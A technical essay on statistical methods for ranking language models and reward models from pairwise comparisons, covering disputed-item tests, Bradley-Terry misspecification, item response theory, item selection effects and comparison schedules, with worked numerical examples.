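Under the scores that Luo and colleagues fitted, their top reward model has a 77% chance of beating the second. If it won that share of all the items the two models dispute, its accuracy would be higher than the second model's by about 1 percentage point with 2% of the pool in dispute, and by about 16 points with 30% in dispute. Counting the disputed items for each pair would distinguish these cases without requiring verdicts on which model is right.

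### McNemar's test

Statisticians have long tested for a difference in accuracy by looking only at disputed items. The standard test is one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If A and B are equally accurate, an item that exactly one of them gets right is as likely to be A's as B's. Given $b+c$ such items, $b$ then behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of $(b+c)/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$. The test measures how many standard deviations $b$ lies from its mean:

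$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Of these, 65 were in complete response before a further course of treatment and 75 after it. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and six lost one, so $z=10/\sqrt{22}\approx2.13$. A difference at least this large would arise about 3.3% of the time if the treatment had no effect. The other 139 patients, whose status stayed the same, are not used in the calculation. Adding 1,000 more patients with unchanged status would leave $z$ the same but shrink the improvement from 6.2 percentage points to 0.9.

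McNemar's test is thus a good precedent for ignoring agreements, but only when testing whether the win share differs from one half. A tiny difference in accuracy can easily be statistically significant if one system wins nearly all of a few dozen disputes.

With few disputed items, the version of the test also matters. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using the normal curve, and gives 5.3% for the same patients. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it is too cautious. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which counts the probability of the observed result at half weight and gives 3.5%. They calculated the mid-p version's false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with a 5% threshold, and it never exceeded 5%. Evaluators of language models still use the exact version. For example, *mimeo* (2026), which tests instructions for AI agents compiled from experts' public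 writings, applies it to question-by-question comparisons. For seven wins in ten, the exact version gives 34% and the mid-p version 23%. Even if the ten items in the opening case had been a random sample of the 200, they would have been weak evidence about which reward model is better.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the disputed items are independent. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, many questions come from the same rule, and a model that gets one of them right tends to get the others right. Its 5,180 questions therefore carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. A test that treats every question as independent gives a p-value of 0.15 for the difference between the two leading models, while a test that treats each rule as one observation gives 0.51. Disputed items can cluster in the same way if a single weakness in one system produces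 many of them.

### How the order can fail with three systems

With two systems, a perfect judge and every disputed item, the order is always right. A third system can break this. Suppose A, B and C answer 1,000 items, with these results:

| Systems that are right | Items |
|---|---|
| All three | 800 |
| Only A | 100 |
| Only B | 20 |
| B and C | 70 |
| Only C | 1 |
| None | 9 |

A is right on 900 items, B on 890 and C on 871. A beats B on the 100 items that only A gets right, and loses on the 20 that only B gets right and the 70 that only B and C get right. The other pairings work the same way.

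| Pair | Disputed items | Wins | Win share of the first | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 190 | 100 to 90 | 0.526 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 171 | 100 to 71 | 0.585 | 2.9 |
| B and C | 21 | 20 to 1 | 0.952 | 1.9 |

A wins both of its pairings. Suppose an evaluator compares each pair equally often, using items drawn at random from those the pair disputes. With enough comparisons, the observed win shares approach the values in the table. Bradley-Terry ranks the systems by their average win share, because every pair has the same number of comparisons. A averages $(0.526+0.585)/2=0.556$, B averages $(0.474+0.952)/2=0.713$, and C averages $(0.415+0.048)/2=0.231$. The fitted scores are about 1.45 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B leads A by the equivalent of 82 Elo points, although A is more accurate and beats B in their direct comparisons.

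More data can't correct this, because the win shares are already exact. B ranks first because of its pairing with C. The two systems get almost the same items right, and B wins nearly all of the 21 items on which they differ. Because every pair is compared equally often, that result counts as much as A's result on 171 items.

The Bradley-Terry model is badly misspecified here. In observed log-odds, A leads B by $\ln(100/90)\approx0.11$ and B leads C by $\ln 20\approx3.00$. If one score each could describe the results, A would lead C by 3.11, but the observed lead is only $\ln(100/71)\approx0.34$. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise between them.

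Perhaps each pair should count in proportion to its number of disputed items. An evaluator would do this by judging each of the 382 disputes once. A then has 200 wins in 361 comparisons, B has 110 in 211, and C has 72 in 192. A has the highest share of wins, but B has the highest fitted score, at about 0.54, compared with 0.51 for A and 0 for C.

If A and B had equal scores, the model would predict 95 wins for each in their 190 comparisons. To reach its total of 200, A would then need to win 105 of its 171 comparisons with C, or 61%, while B would need 15 of 21, or 71%. But equal scores imply equal win rates against C, so the fit raises B's score above A's until the predicted totals match the actual ones. In effect, B gets credit for harder opponents, since it met C far less often than A did. This credit makes Bradley-Terry useful in sport, where a strong team may face a difficult schedule,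 but here it outweighs A's narrow win over B.

Ranking systems by their average win share on disputed cases can still put them in order of accuracy. In *Decision Models*, the configurations SL-A, SL-I and SL-N were right on 95.9%, 95.3% and 94.4% of the cases. SL-A beat SL-I by 22 disputed cases to 16 and SL-N by 21 to 6, and SL-I beat SL-N by 23 to 14. Their average win shares are 0.68, 0.52 and 0.30, in the same order as their accuracies. These pairs have similar numbers of disputed cases (38, 27 and 37), whereas the numbers in the invented example range from 21 to 190.

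### Counting agreements as half-wins

The accuracy order returns if the evaluator keeps all 1,000 items and gives each system half a win whenever both are right or both are wrong. A's total against B is then its $b$ wins plus half of the $N-b-c$ agreements. As a share of all items, this is

$$h_{AB}=\frac{b+\tfrac12(N-b-c)}{N}=\frac12+\frac{\text{acc}_A-\text{acc}_B}{2}.$$

In the example, A scores 0.505 against B and 0.5145 against C, and B scores 0.5095 against C. The averages are 0.510 for A, 0.502 for B and 0.488 for C, so they rank the three in order of accuracy.

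This works for any number of systems. With $n$ systems, the average score of system $k$ against the others is

$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2(n-1)}\left(\text{acc}_k-\overline{\text{acc}}\right),$$

where $\overline{\text{acc}}$ is the mean accuracy of all $n$. A more accurate system always has a higher average. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, makes the remaining link explicit: when every model meets every other on every task, Bradley-Terry scores and average win rates give the same order. Half-wins on the full set of items therefore reproduce the accuracy order exactly, even when the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified.

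The scores also become easier to interpret, though much smaller. For systems close in accuracy, each percentage point of difference in accuracy corresponds to about 3.5 Elo points. A leads B by 3.5 Elo points, and B leads C by 6.6. For the two invented pairs that dispute 2% and 30% of items, the Elo gaps shrink from 382 and 70 to about 6 and 21, so the pair with the larger accuracy gap now also has the larger Elo gap.

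Counting ties between language models as half-wins is already common practice. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* follows Arena's convention of turning a tie into two results of half weight, one for each side. Luo and colleagues instead discard agreements. Both choices can be sensible, but they give the score different meanings. Their score would have to include the discarded agreements to reflect accuracy over the whole pool.

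A further option is to give ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two classic models of this kind, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},$$

where $\nu$ is at least 1. A larger $\nu$ makes wins rarer for both sides and leaves more room for ties. In both models, two systems tie more often the closer their scores are. That is plausible for chess players, but systems can also agree often because they share training data or make the same mistakes. In the three-system example, B and C agree on 97.9% of items and A and B on only 81%, although A and B are closer in accuracy.

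When two reward models agree on an item, each gets half a win whichever response is better, so the item needs no verdict. The evaluator can count these agreements by computer, which would cover most items in a large pool, and collect verdicts only on disputed items, provided that the judged items are a random sample of the disputes or include all of them. Judging only the ten largest discrepancies per pair doesn't meet this condition.

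### Rankings compared with known accuracy

The three-system example proves that the order can fail, but not that it often does. *Correct Looks Better*, a 2026 ICML paper by Remeli and Hardt, compared Bradley-Terry rankings with accuracy on five benchmarks that have answer keys. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond contain difficult academic questions, SimpleQA asks for short facts, GSM8K contains the school maths problems that Feng and colleagues also used, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks. Between 10 and 27 models were ranked on each. The language model gpt-oss-20b judged pairs of answers to the same question by choosing the one it was more confident was correct. It did not see the answer key, and it had to choose even when both answers were right or both were wrong.

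On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings put 6% to 8.9% of model pairs in opposite orders. For the 27 models on GSM8K, that is 26 of 351 pairs. On SimpleQA the figure was 20%, which is still respectable given that the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. When the same judge instead marked each answer right or wrong separately, the figure rose to 38.2%.

Remeli and Hardt then repeated the ranking using only the comparisons in which exactly one answer was right. These disputed comparisons made up 26% to 37% of the total, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Agreement was similar or better on MMLU-Pro but worse on GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. Remeli and Hardt suspect that too few comparisons remained for those two benchmarks (1,956 and 3,061).

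This is good evidence that disputed items can recover the accuracy order in practice. However, Remeli and Hardt chose the comparisons before checking which model was right, and then filtered them, so pairs of models with more disputes kept more comparisons. This matches the weighted version of the three-system example, where B's false lead almost disappears. A competition with ten items per pair matches the other version, where B leads by 82 Elo points. Feng and colleagues' competition between language models used equal numbers of items per pair and still came close to the accuracy order on GSM8K, but its seven models ranged from 11% to 93% accuracy, and gaps that wide are hard to reverse.

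Remeli and Hardt also removed between 13% and 29% of the models on each benchmark so that no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. To check the effect, they put the close models back for GSM8K, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. That check used all comparisons, not only the disputed ones, so it doesn't show how well disputed items separate models of nearly equal accuracy.

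The undisputed comparisons were also informative. A ranking based only on pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong still had a tau of 0.68, against 0.80 for all comparisons. One cause was that some models kept repeating text after their final answer. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard, and the judge's preference for that answer fell from 65% to 29%. When exactly one of the two answers was right, the repetition made no clear difference. Less accurate models repeated themselves more, so the judge's bias against repetition happened to favour the accurate ones. But a developer could change the ranking by fixing a model's repetition without making the model any more accurate.

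Forcing a choice between two correct answers can badly distort a ranking. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compares nine classifiers that detect toxic comments. Each classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and in each pairwise comparison the one closer to the correct label wins. The correlation between the Bradley-Terry ranking and the accuracy ranking was −0.23. XGBoost, the least accurate classifier at 75.4%, came first in the Bradley-Terry ranking. It output only 0 or 1, so its correct answers matched the label exactly and beat correct answers that other classifiers gave with less than complete confidence.

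Levtsov and Ustalov then rounded all the outputs to 0 or 1 and counted ties as half-wins. This made 88% of comparisons ties, and the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.93. It fell short of 1 partly because they sampled the comparisons for each pair instead of using every comment. The two rankings differed only in the order of five classifiers whose accuracies were within 1.2 percentage points of one another. The organisers had not published the correct labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the majority vote of the nine classifiers. On a second dataset, in which eight methods sorted reviews into five classes of sentiment, the correlation after rounding was only 0.69. They conclude that pairwise rankings need many comparisons when ties are frequent, a requirement that discarding agreements avoids.

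### Caring about the disputed items themselves

A user may reply that they don't need to know average accuracy. If every serious system handles the easy items, the choice of system matters only for the disputed ones. Luo and colleagues defend their method partly on these grounds, saying it examines edge cases that fixed benchmarks often miss.

For someone considering a switch from one system to another, the win share is the share of changed results that change for the better. In the three-system example, replacing C with B would change 21 results, with 20 improvements and one new error. Replacing C with A would change 171, with 100 improvements and 71 new errors. A brings the larger net gain, 29 items against 19, but a company whose customers depend on answers that are now correct could reasonably choose B. It could not have learned the number of new errors from the accuracy figures alone.

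This is a reason to publish the results for each pair, along with the number of disputed items. It supports combining them into one ranking less strongly, because the disputed items differ from pair to pair. B's score combines its results on 190 items against A with its results on 21 items against C, and neither set consists of the items that are difficult in general.

A user who wants to know which system is best on contentious items can score all three on the same 191 items, those that at least one system gets right and at least one gets wrong. A is right on 100 of them, B on 90 and C on 71. This order must match the order for overall accuracy because the systems have identical results on the other 809 items.

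## When item selection preserves the ranking

A system that wins most of the sharpest disagreements may not win most of the milder ones. This depends on how its chance of success varies from item to item. Educational testers have long modelled this variation because they give different students different questions but must report all the scores on one scale. Their models, known as item response theory, show which kinds of selection preserve a ranking.

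### When difficulty cancels

The simplest of these is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. Each system $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each item $v$ has a difficulty $\delta_v$, and the probability that the system gets the item right is

$$P(i\text{ right on }v)=\frac{e^{\theta_i-\delta_v}}{1+e^{\theta_i-\delta_v}}.$$

A system has an even chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The model also assumes that the two systems' results on an item are independent, given their abilities and the item's difficulty.

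The probability that only A is right is A's chance of success times B's chance of failure, and likewise for B:

$$P(\text{only A})=\frac{e^{\theta_A-\delta_v}}{Q},\qquad P(\text{only B})=\frac{e^{\theta_B-\delta_v}}{Q},$$

where $Q=(1+e^{\theta_A-\delta_v})(1+e^{\theta_B-\delta_v})$ in both cases. Dividing one by the other removes both $Q$ and $\delta_v$ and leaves odds of $e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$. Given that exactly one system is right, the probability that it is A is therefore

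$$\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with abilities as the scores. Hamilton and colleagues trace the derivation to a 1978 paper by Andrich.

Suppose A's ability exceeds B's by 1. On an item whose difficulty equals B's ability, A is right 73% of the time and B is right 50% of the time, so only A is right 36.6% of the time and only B 13.4%. On an item three units harder, only A is right 11.4% of the time and only B 4.2%. The easier item causes a dispute more than three times as often, but A wins 73% of the disputes on both items.

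An evaluator can therefore favour hard or easy items, or even use different items for each pair, without changing what the Bradley-Terry scores estimate. The more able system is also more likely to get any given item right, so ordering systems by score matches ordering them by expected accuracy on any set of items. With enough comparisons, the three-system reversal described in the previous section can't happen.

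The assumption behind this is strong, though many benchmarks rely on something close to it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that the Rasch model follows if a single ability explains all the answers and the total number of right answers contains all the information in the data about that ability. The model implies that any two items must be positively correlated, so systems that get one right tend to get the other right. An evaluator can check this.

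The cancellation also requires an item to be equally difficult for both systems. A question that only one system saw in training has no single $\delta_v$. The same problem arises with translated questions. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) assumes that a question keeps its difficulty in translation, so that difficulty cancels when a model answers it in two languages. But *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that difficulty relative to English shifted significantly for an average of 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, and 32% of those in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

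### Items that separate systems more sharply

Some items separate strong systems from weak ones better than others do. A common extension of the Rasch model gives each item a discrimination $a_v$ as well as a difficulty:

$$P(i\text{ right on }v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_v(\theta_i-\delta_v)}}.$$

Discrimination determines how sharply the chance of success changes around the item's difficulty (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). The same division as before cancels difficulty but not discrimination, giving log-odds of $a_v(\theta_A-\theta_B)$ in favor of A on a disputed item.

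Suppose systems A and B have abilities of 0.5 and −0.5, and an item has a difficulty of 0. If the item's discrimination is 1, A is right 62% of the time and B 38%, and when only one of them is right, it is A 73% of the time. If the discrimination is 3, these figures become 82%, 18% and 95%. A's Elo lead is 174 points in the first case and 521 in the second. A search for differing outputs will tend to favour items with high discrimination, which may be one more reason why Feng and colleagues' ratings were so much more spread out on selected items than on random ones.

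However much the gap widens, A wins more than half of the disputes on every item, so it is expected to win more than half of any selection of those disputes. This requires only that every item has positive discrimination. An item with a wrong answer key can have negative discrimination, because the more able system is then more likely to lose the point.

This protects the order of each pair, but not necessarily the order of a whole ranking. Suppose A, B and C have abilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the evaluator compares A with B on items of discrimination 1, B with C on items of discrimination 4, and A with C on items of discrimination 0.5. The log-odds are 0.2, 3.2 and 0.5, which give average win shares of 59% for A and 71% for B. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry puts B first because of its lopsided result against C, as in the three-system reversal. The order would have been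 right if every pair had received the same mix of high- and low-discrimination items. A maximum discrepancy competition searches for items separately for each pair, so its design does not ensure the same mix.

Human votes on Arena show a similar distortion, but it depends on the pair of models rather than on the item. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and multiplied the score gap between related models by a factor estimated from the data. The factor was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which often makes one visibly better.

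Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 Elo points, and no two related models swapped places. The change was small mainly because about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models. Related pairs make up a larger share of Luo and colleagues' competition between reward models. Five of its ten entrants are Skywork models, so 10 of the 45 pairs are from one family. A similar effect could matter more there, though nobody has measured it.

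An evaluator could try to estimate each item's discrimination and adjust for it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses such estimates to choose questions for language models, since a highly discriminating item reveals most about a system whose ability is close to the item's difficulty. But estimating discrimination takes many test-takers. Psychologists can calibrate an item on thousands of people, while *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration on tens or hundreds of language models can be much less precise. The items with the highest estimates will include some that scored high by chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* checks for this by taking the 25 most discriminating items according to one half of its models and measuring their discrimination on the other half, but ten reward models are too few for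 such a check.

### Two abilities

Systems may also be good at different things. Suppose A leads B by 1 in maths and trails by 2 in writing, and 80% of the items they dispute are maths. A wins 73% of the maths disputes and 12% of the writing disputes, so its overall win share is

$$0.8\times0.731+0.2\times0.119\approx0.61.$$

A is therefore the more accurate system, with a lead of about 77 Elo points on disputed items.

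Now suppose the evaluator judges only the items with the largest expected gap between the two systems' chances of success. In maths, the gap is widest when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities, where A has a 62% chance and B has 38%, a gap of 24 percentage points. In writing, the widest gap is 46 percentage points, with B at 73% and A at 27%. If the pool has enough writing items of middling difficulty, the evaluator selects only those. A then wins 12% of the comparisons and trails B by about 347 Elo points.

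The order reversed even though there were only two systems, the judge was perfect and the selection rule treated both systems alike. Judging more of the top items would only make the wrong order look more certain until the evaluator had finished the writing items and reached the maths items.

A short formula shows what went wrong. For each disputed item, let $s$ be the probability that the rule selects it and $w$ the probability that A wins it. With averages taken over all disputed items, A's expected win share on the selected ones is

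$$\frac{E[sw]}{E[s]}=E[w]+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)}{E[s]}.$$

The first term on the right is A's win share on all disputed items, and the second is the error due to selection. In the example, $s$ is 1 for writing and 0 for maths, and the error is −0.49.

Selection is harmless when $s$ and $w$ are uncorrelated. This holds for a random sample, where every disputed item has the same $s$, and under the Rasch model, where every disputed item has the same $w$. Even a large error can't reverse the order of two systems if $w$ is above one half for every disputed item. If A had led by 1 in maths and by 0.2 in writing, it would have been ahead in expectation on any selection of items. The order of a pair is therefore preserved if the same system is ahead on every kind of item, even when the items don't all measure a single ability.

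### Ignorable selection and adaptive tests

Computerised adaptive tests also select items, giving a student a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so two students may see almost entirely different questions. Their scores are still comparable if the test's model is right.

The justification comes from Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data. When a student never sees a question, the answer is missing, and *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing* applies Rubin's concepts to the different ways this can happen. Selection is ignorable when the analyst can fit the model as if the questions had been fixed in advance. This is the case if two conditions hold. First, the chance that an answer is missing may depend on the data the analyst has, but not on what the missing answer would have been. Second, the selection rule must not use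 the student's ability as a hidden input.

An adaptive test meets both conditions, because it chooses the next question from the answers so far. Let $v_t$ be the $t$-th question and $x_t$ the answer to it. The probability of the whole test is

$$\prod_t P(v_t\mid\text{earlier questions and answers})\;P(x_t\mid v_t,\theta).$$

The ability $\theta$ appears only in the second factor, so the first factor does not affect which value of $\theta$ fits best.

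*Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) resolves an apparent paradox in adaptive testing. Item response theory assumes that, for a student of given ability, the answer to one question does not affect the answer to another. Suppose a student of ability 0 starts with a question of difficulty 0, then gets one of difficulty 1 after a right answer or −1 after a wrong one. The student's chance of answering the second question correctly is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so the two answers are related. The paper resolves this by including the selection of items explicitly in the notation. Given which question the student received, the earlier answer does not change the chance of answering it correctly.

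Other missing answers can bias the ability estimate. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) considers omitted questions and questions that students choose for themselves, as well as adaptive tests. A student who skips questions that look too hard leaves out mostly answers that would have been wrong, so scoring only the attempted questions would overstate the student's ability.

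Maximum discrepancy selection differs from both cases. An adaptive test chooses each question using marked answers to earlier ones, whereas a discrepancy search chooses an item using both systems' unmarked outputs on that item. Because the evaluator has these outputs for the whole pool, the missing verdicts can still satisfy Rubin's condition, but only if the analysis takes the outputs into account. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only who won, so the selection is ignorable in that fit only if the size of the discrepancy gives no information about the winner beyond what the two systems' scores give.

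Selecting the items with the largest discrepancy can change the ranking, because a reward model's strongest preferences may be right more often or less often than its others. Suppose two reward models dispute 100 items and each is right on 50. If the first model's most extreme preferences tend to be mistakes, it might be right on only two of the ten items with the largest discrepancy and on 48 of the other 90. A Rasch model with equal abilities would describe the full set of disputes well, but the ten selected items would put the first reward model far behind.

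### How much rankings vary by prompt

Selection can reverse the true order of two systems only if each is ahead on some kinds of items, as is often the case with language models. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, used up to 1.5 million Arena votes to train a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models on that prompt. According to its predictions, OpenAI's o1-mini is substantially better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and substantially worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

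Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held out of training. The ordinary leaderboard, with one score per model, predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss. Prompt-specific scores improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. In a live test on Arena, a router sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. The best router reached a rating of 1389, against 1364 for the best single model available to it. These results are strong evidence that the differences between prompts are real, because the votes were not used in training. The router's gain is modest, however, since a lead of 25 Elo points means winning about 54% of the time.

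This kind of variation also makes the Bradley-Terry model misspecified. Frick and colleagues note that even if the model holds exactly on every prompt, win rates averaged over many prompts no longer follow it. A different mixture of prompts would also give different scores.

Newer work finds larger reversals, with more uncertainty. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) ranked ten models on about 140,000 Arena votes, letting each model's score depend on ten labels such as "code" and "creativity". Grok-4 came last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and each 95% confidence interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max came second on the coding prompts and ninth on the creative ones.

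Grok-4's last place depends partly on the assumption that the effects of different labels add up, and a "complex coding" prompt carries six labels. On prompts labelled only as code, Grok-4 came fifth, with an interval from third to eighth. Many of the other intervals are even wider. DeepSeek-R1, for example, ranked first for creative writing, but its interval runs from first to seventh.

Some orders did hold across all ten labels. ChatGPT-4o was always in the top five, and Amazon's Nova-pro was never higher than seventh. If ChatGPT-4o is ahead of Nova-pro on every kind of prompt, a search for disagreements between them is unlikely to rank Nova-pro higher. The same can't be assumed for Grok-4 and Qwen-Max.

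Language may matter as well as subject. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided votes from the same dataset into hundreds of groups by language, language family and task, and fitted a separate ranking to each group. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but 52nd for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings for single languages or families predicted the votes within their own groups much better than the overall ranking did.

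These results probably exaggerate the variation. Moondra and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, in which the average model would appear less than twice, and they tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking can match a small group's votes closely just by fitting chance results. Random groups produced a narrower spread of scores than language groups, which suggests that some of the variation is real. But grouping by task alone, which leaves many more votes in each group, gave predictions hardly better than the overall ranking's.

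*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, for most users, a ranking based on their own preferences bears almost no relation to the ranking for everyone. Chance will account for part of this difference, because one person's votes are a small sample.

In Arena's data, the effect of the prompt is hard to separate from the effect of the pair of models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page that publishes votes of this kind item by item, notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. Researchers therefore can't estimate the difficulty or discrimination of a single Arena prompt as they could for a benchmark question. They have to group prompts by label instead, and *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) points out that many prompts carry several labels.

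Rankings within a narrow field can be much more stable. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models on 120 tasks that involve building interactive data dashboards. Leaving out any one topic moved no model by more than two places and reversed the order of at most two of the 28 model pairs. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may be enough to describe language models even across subjects, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. It checked this idea on five MMLU subjects.

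MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, so this check can't show whether the same ability also determines performance in creative writing, where the Arena studies find some of the largest changes in rank. Even if one ability matters most, a less important one can decide the order of two systems that are almost equal in the first.

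## How the schedule of comparisons shapes the scores

Item selection affects the result of each pairing, while the schedule (how often each pair of systems meets) affects how those results combine into scores. A Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for the strength of each system's opponents, so in principle the schedule shouldn't matter if one score per system describes every pairing. Otherwise, two evaluators using different schedules can measure every pairing they run without error and still publish opposite rankings.

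### When finite scores exist

Some schedules can't produce a single ranking of all the systems. If A and B are compared only with each other, and so are C and D, the data can't place A relative to C, because adding the same constant to the scores of A and B doesn't change the predicted probabilities for any comparison that was made. The schedule has to link every pair of systems, either directly or through a chain of opponents.

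Even a linked schedule can fail to give finite scores. If A beats B ten times out of ten and neither meets anyone else, the probability of that record is $p_{AB}^{10}$. This is 0.28 when A leads by 2, 0.94 when A leads by 5 and 0.9995 when A leads by 10. The probability keeps rising as the lead grows, so no finite lead fits best. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. The fitted scores are finite and unique if and only if, for every way of dividing the systems into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

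A clean sweep in one pairing is therefore harmless if the winner loses some games to another model. Suppose C joins, and A and B each beat C seven times out of ten. C's three wins over A limit how far A's score can rise, and the fitted score for A is 1.66 higher than B's, which gives A an 84% chance of beating B.

When the condition fails, the evaluator has to add something to the data or the likelihood. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) adds a small number of wins, $\varepsilon$, to both sides of every pair that met. A 10–0 record then gives odds of $(10+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. The lead is 529 Elo points if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, 802 if it is 0.1 and 1,200 if it is 0.01, so its size depends on the evaluator's choice of $\varepsilon$.

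The order can also depend on the value of $\varepsilon$. An older method adds $\varepsilon$ to every pair, including those that never met. In a four-system example from Yan, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5 under this method swaps second and third place. Yan's version gives the same order for all six values tried, from 0.001 to 2.

Searching for sharp disagreements and judging only ten per pair of models makes a model more likely to win every comparison. But in the reward-model competition of Luo and colleagues, even the top model lost about 8 of its 90 comparisons, so their penalty probably had little effect on its score of 2.488.

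### How precise the scores are

The schedule also determines how accurately a finite score gap can be estimated. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, analyse this by treating the schedule as an electrical network. Each system is a junction and each comparison a wire between two junctions. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the resistance of the whole network measured between $i$ and $j$. It falls when the two systems meet more often or share more opponents. For $n$ systems whose true scores lie within a bounded range, the error in the estimated gap between $i$ and $j$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

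$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n}+\frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

The spectral gap, $\lambda_2$, measures how well connected the whole network is. It is small if, for example, only a few comparisons join two large groups of systems.

When all the systems are about equally strong, the standard error of the gap between systems $i$ and $j$ is roughly $2\sqrt{R_{ij}}$, where $R_{ij}$ is the electrical resistance between them if each comparison is treated as a wire of resistance 1. Suppose an evaluator collects 30 verdicts on systems A, B and C. With 15 on A against B and 15 on B against C, the resistance between A and C is $1/15+1/15$, and the standard error of their gap is 0.73, or 127 Elo points. With ten on each pair, the direct route from A to C has a resistance of 1/10 and the route through B has 2/10. The two routes in parallel have a resistance of 1/15, so the standard error falls to 0.52, or 90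 Elo points.

By the same arithmetic, ten reward models with ten items per pair give a standard error of about 110 Elo points for each gap from direct comparisons alone, and about 49 when the indirect routes are added. This is a best case, because uneven matches provide less information. The fourth and fifth models in Luo and colleagues' ranking are only 11 Elo points apart. Sargent and colleagues also report large uncertainty on a public leaderboard, Arena's maths leaderboard, where the top model in October 2026 had plausible ranks from 1 to 29.

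Earlier theory mostly required schedules to be fairly balanced. Han and colleagues show that in a large field where every pair has some minimum chance of being compared, comparing a few pairs far more often doesn't make the scores less accurate. But they assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, and indirect comparisons depend on that assumption. A's record against B and B's record against C are evidence about A against C only if the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C add up to the log-odds of A beating C.

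### Why different schedules give different scores

Let $f_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the true rate at which $i$ beats $j$. As the data grow, the log-likelihood per comparison approaches

$$\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}\left[q_{ij}\ln p_{ij}+q_{ji}\ln p_{ji}\right],$$

and the fit chooses the scores that make this sum largest. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, one set of scores maximises every term at once, and the frequencies $f_{ij}$ don't matter. If the model is misspecified, no set of scores does so. The fit then has to compromise between pairs, and it favours those that meet most often. At the maximum,

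$$\sum_j f_{kj}\left(q_{kj}-p_{kj}\right)=0\quad\text{for every system }k.$$

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, call this the stability equation and derive it from Elo updates. On average, a match between $k$ and $j$ changes $k$'s rating by the step size times $q_{kj}-p_{kj}$, so the equation describes ratings that have stopped drifting. They prove that for any fixed schedule that links all the systems, the equation has exactly one solution once the arbitrary zero point is set. Elo ratings therefore tend towards definite values even when a single number describes each system poorly, and this problem cannot be detected from the ratings alone.

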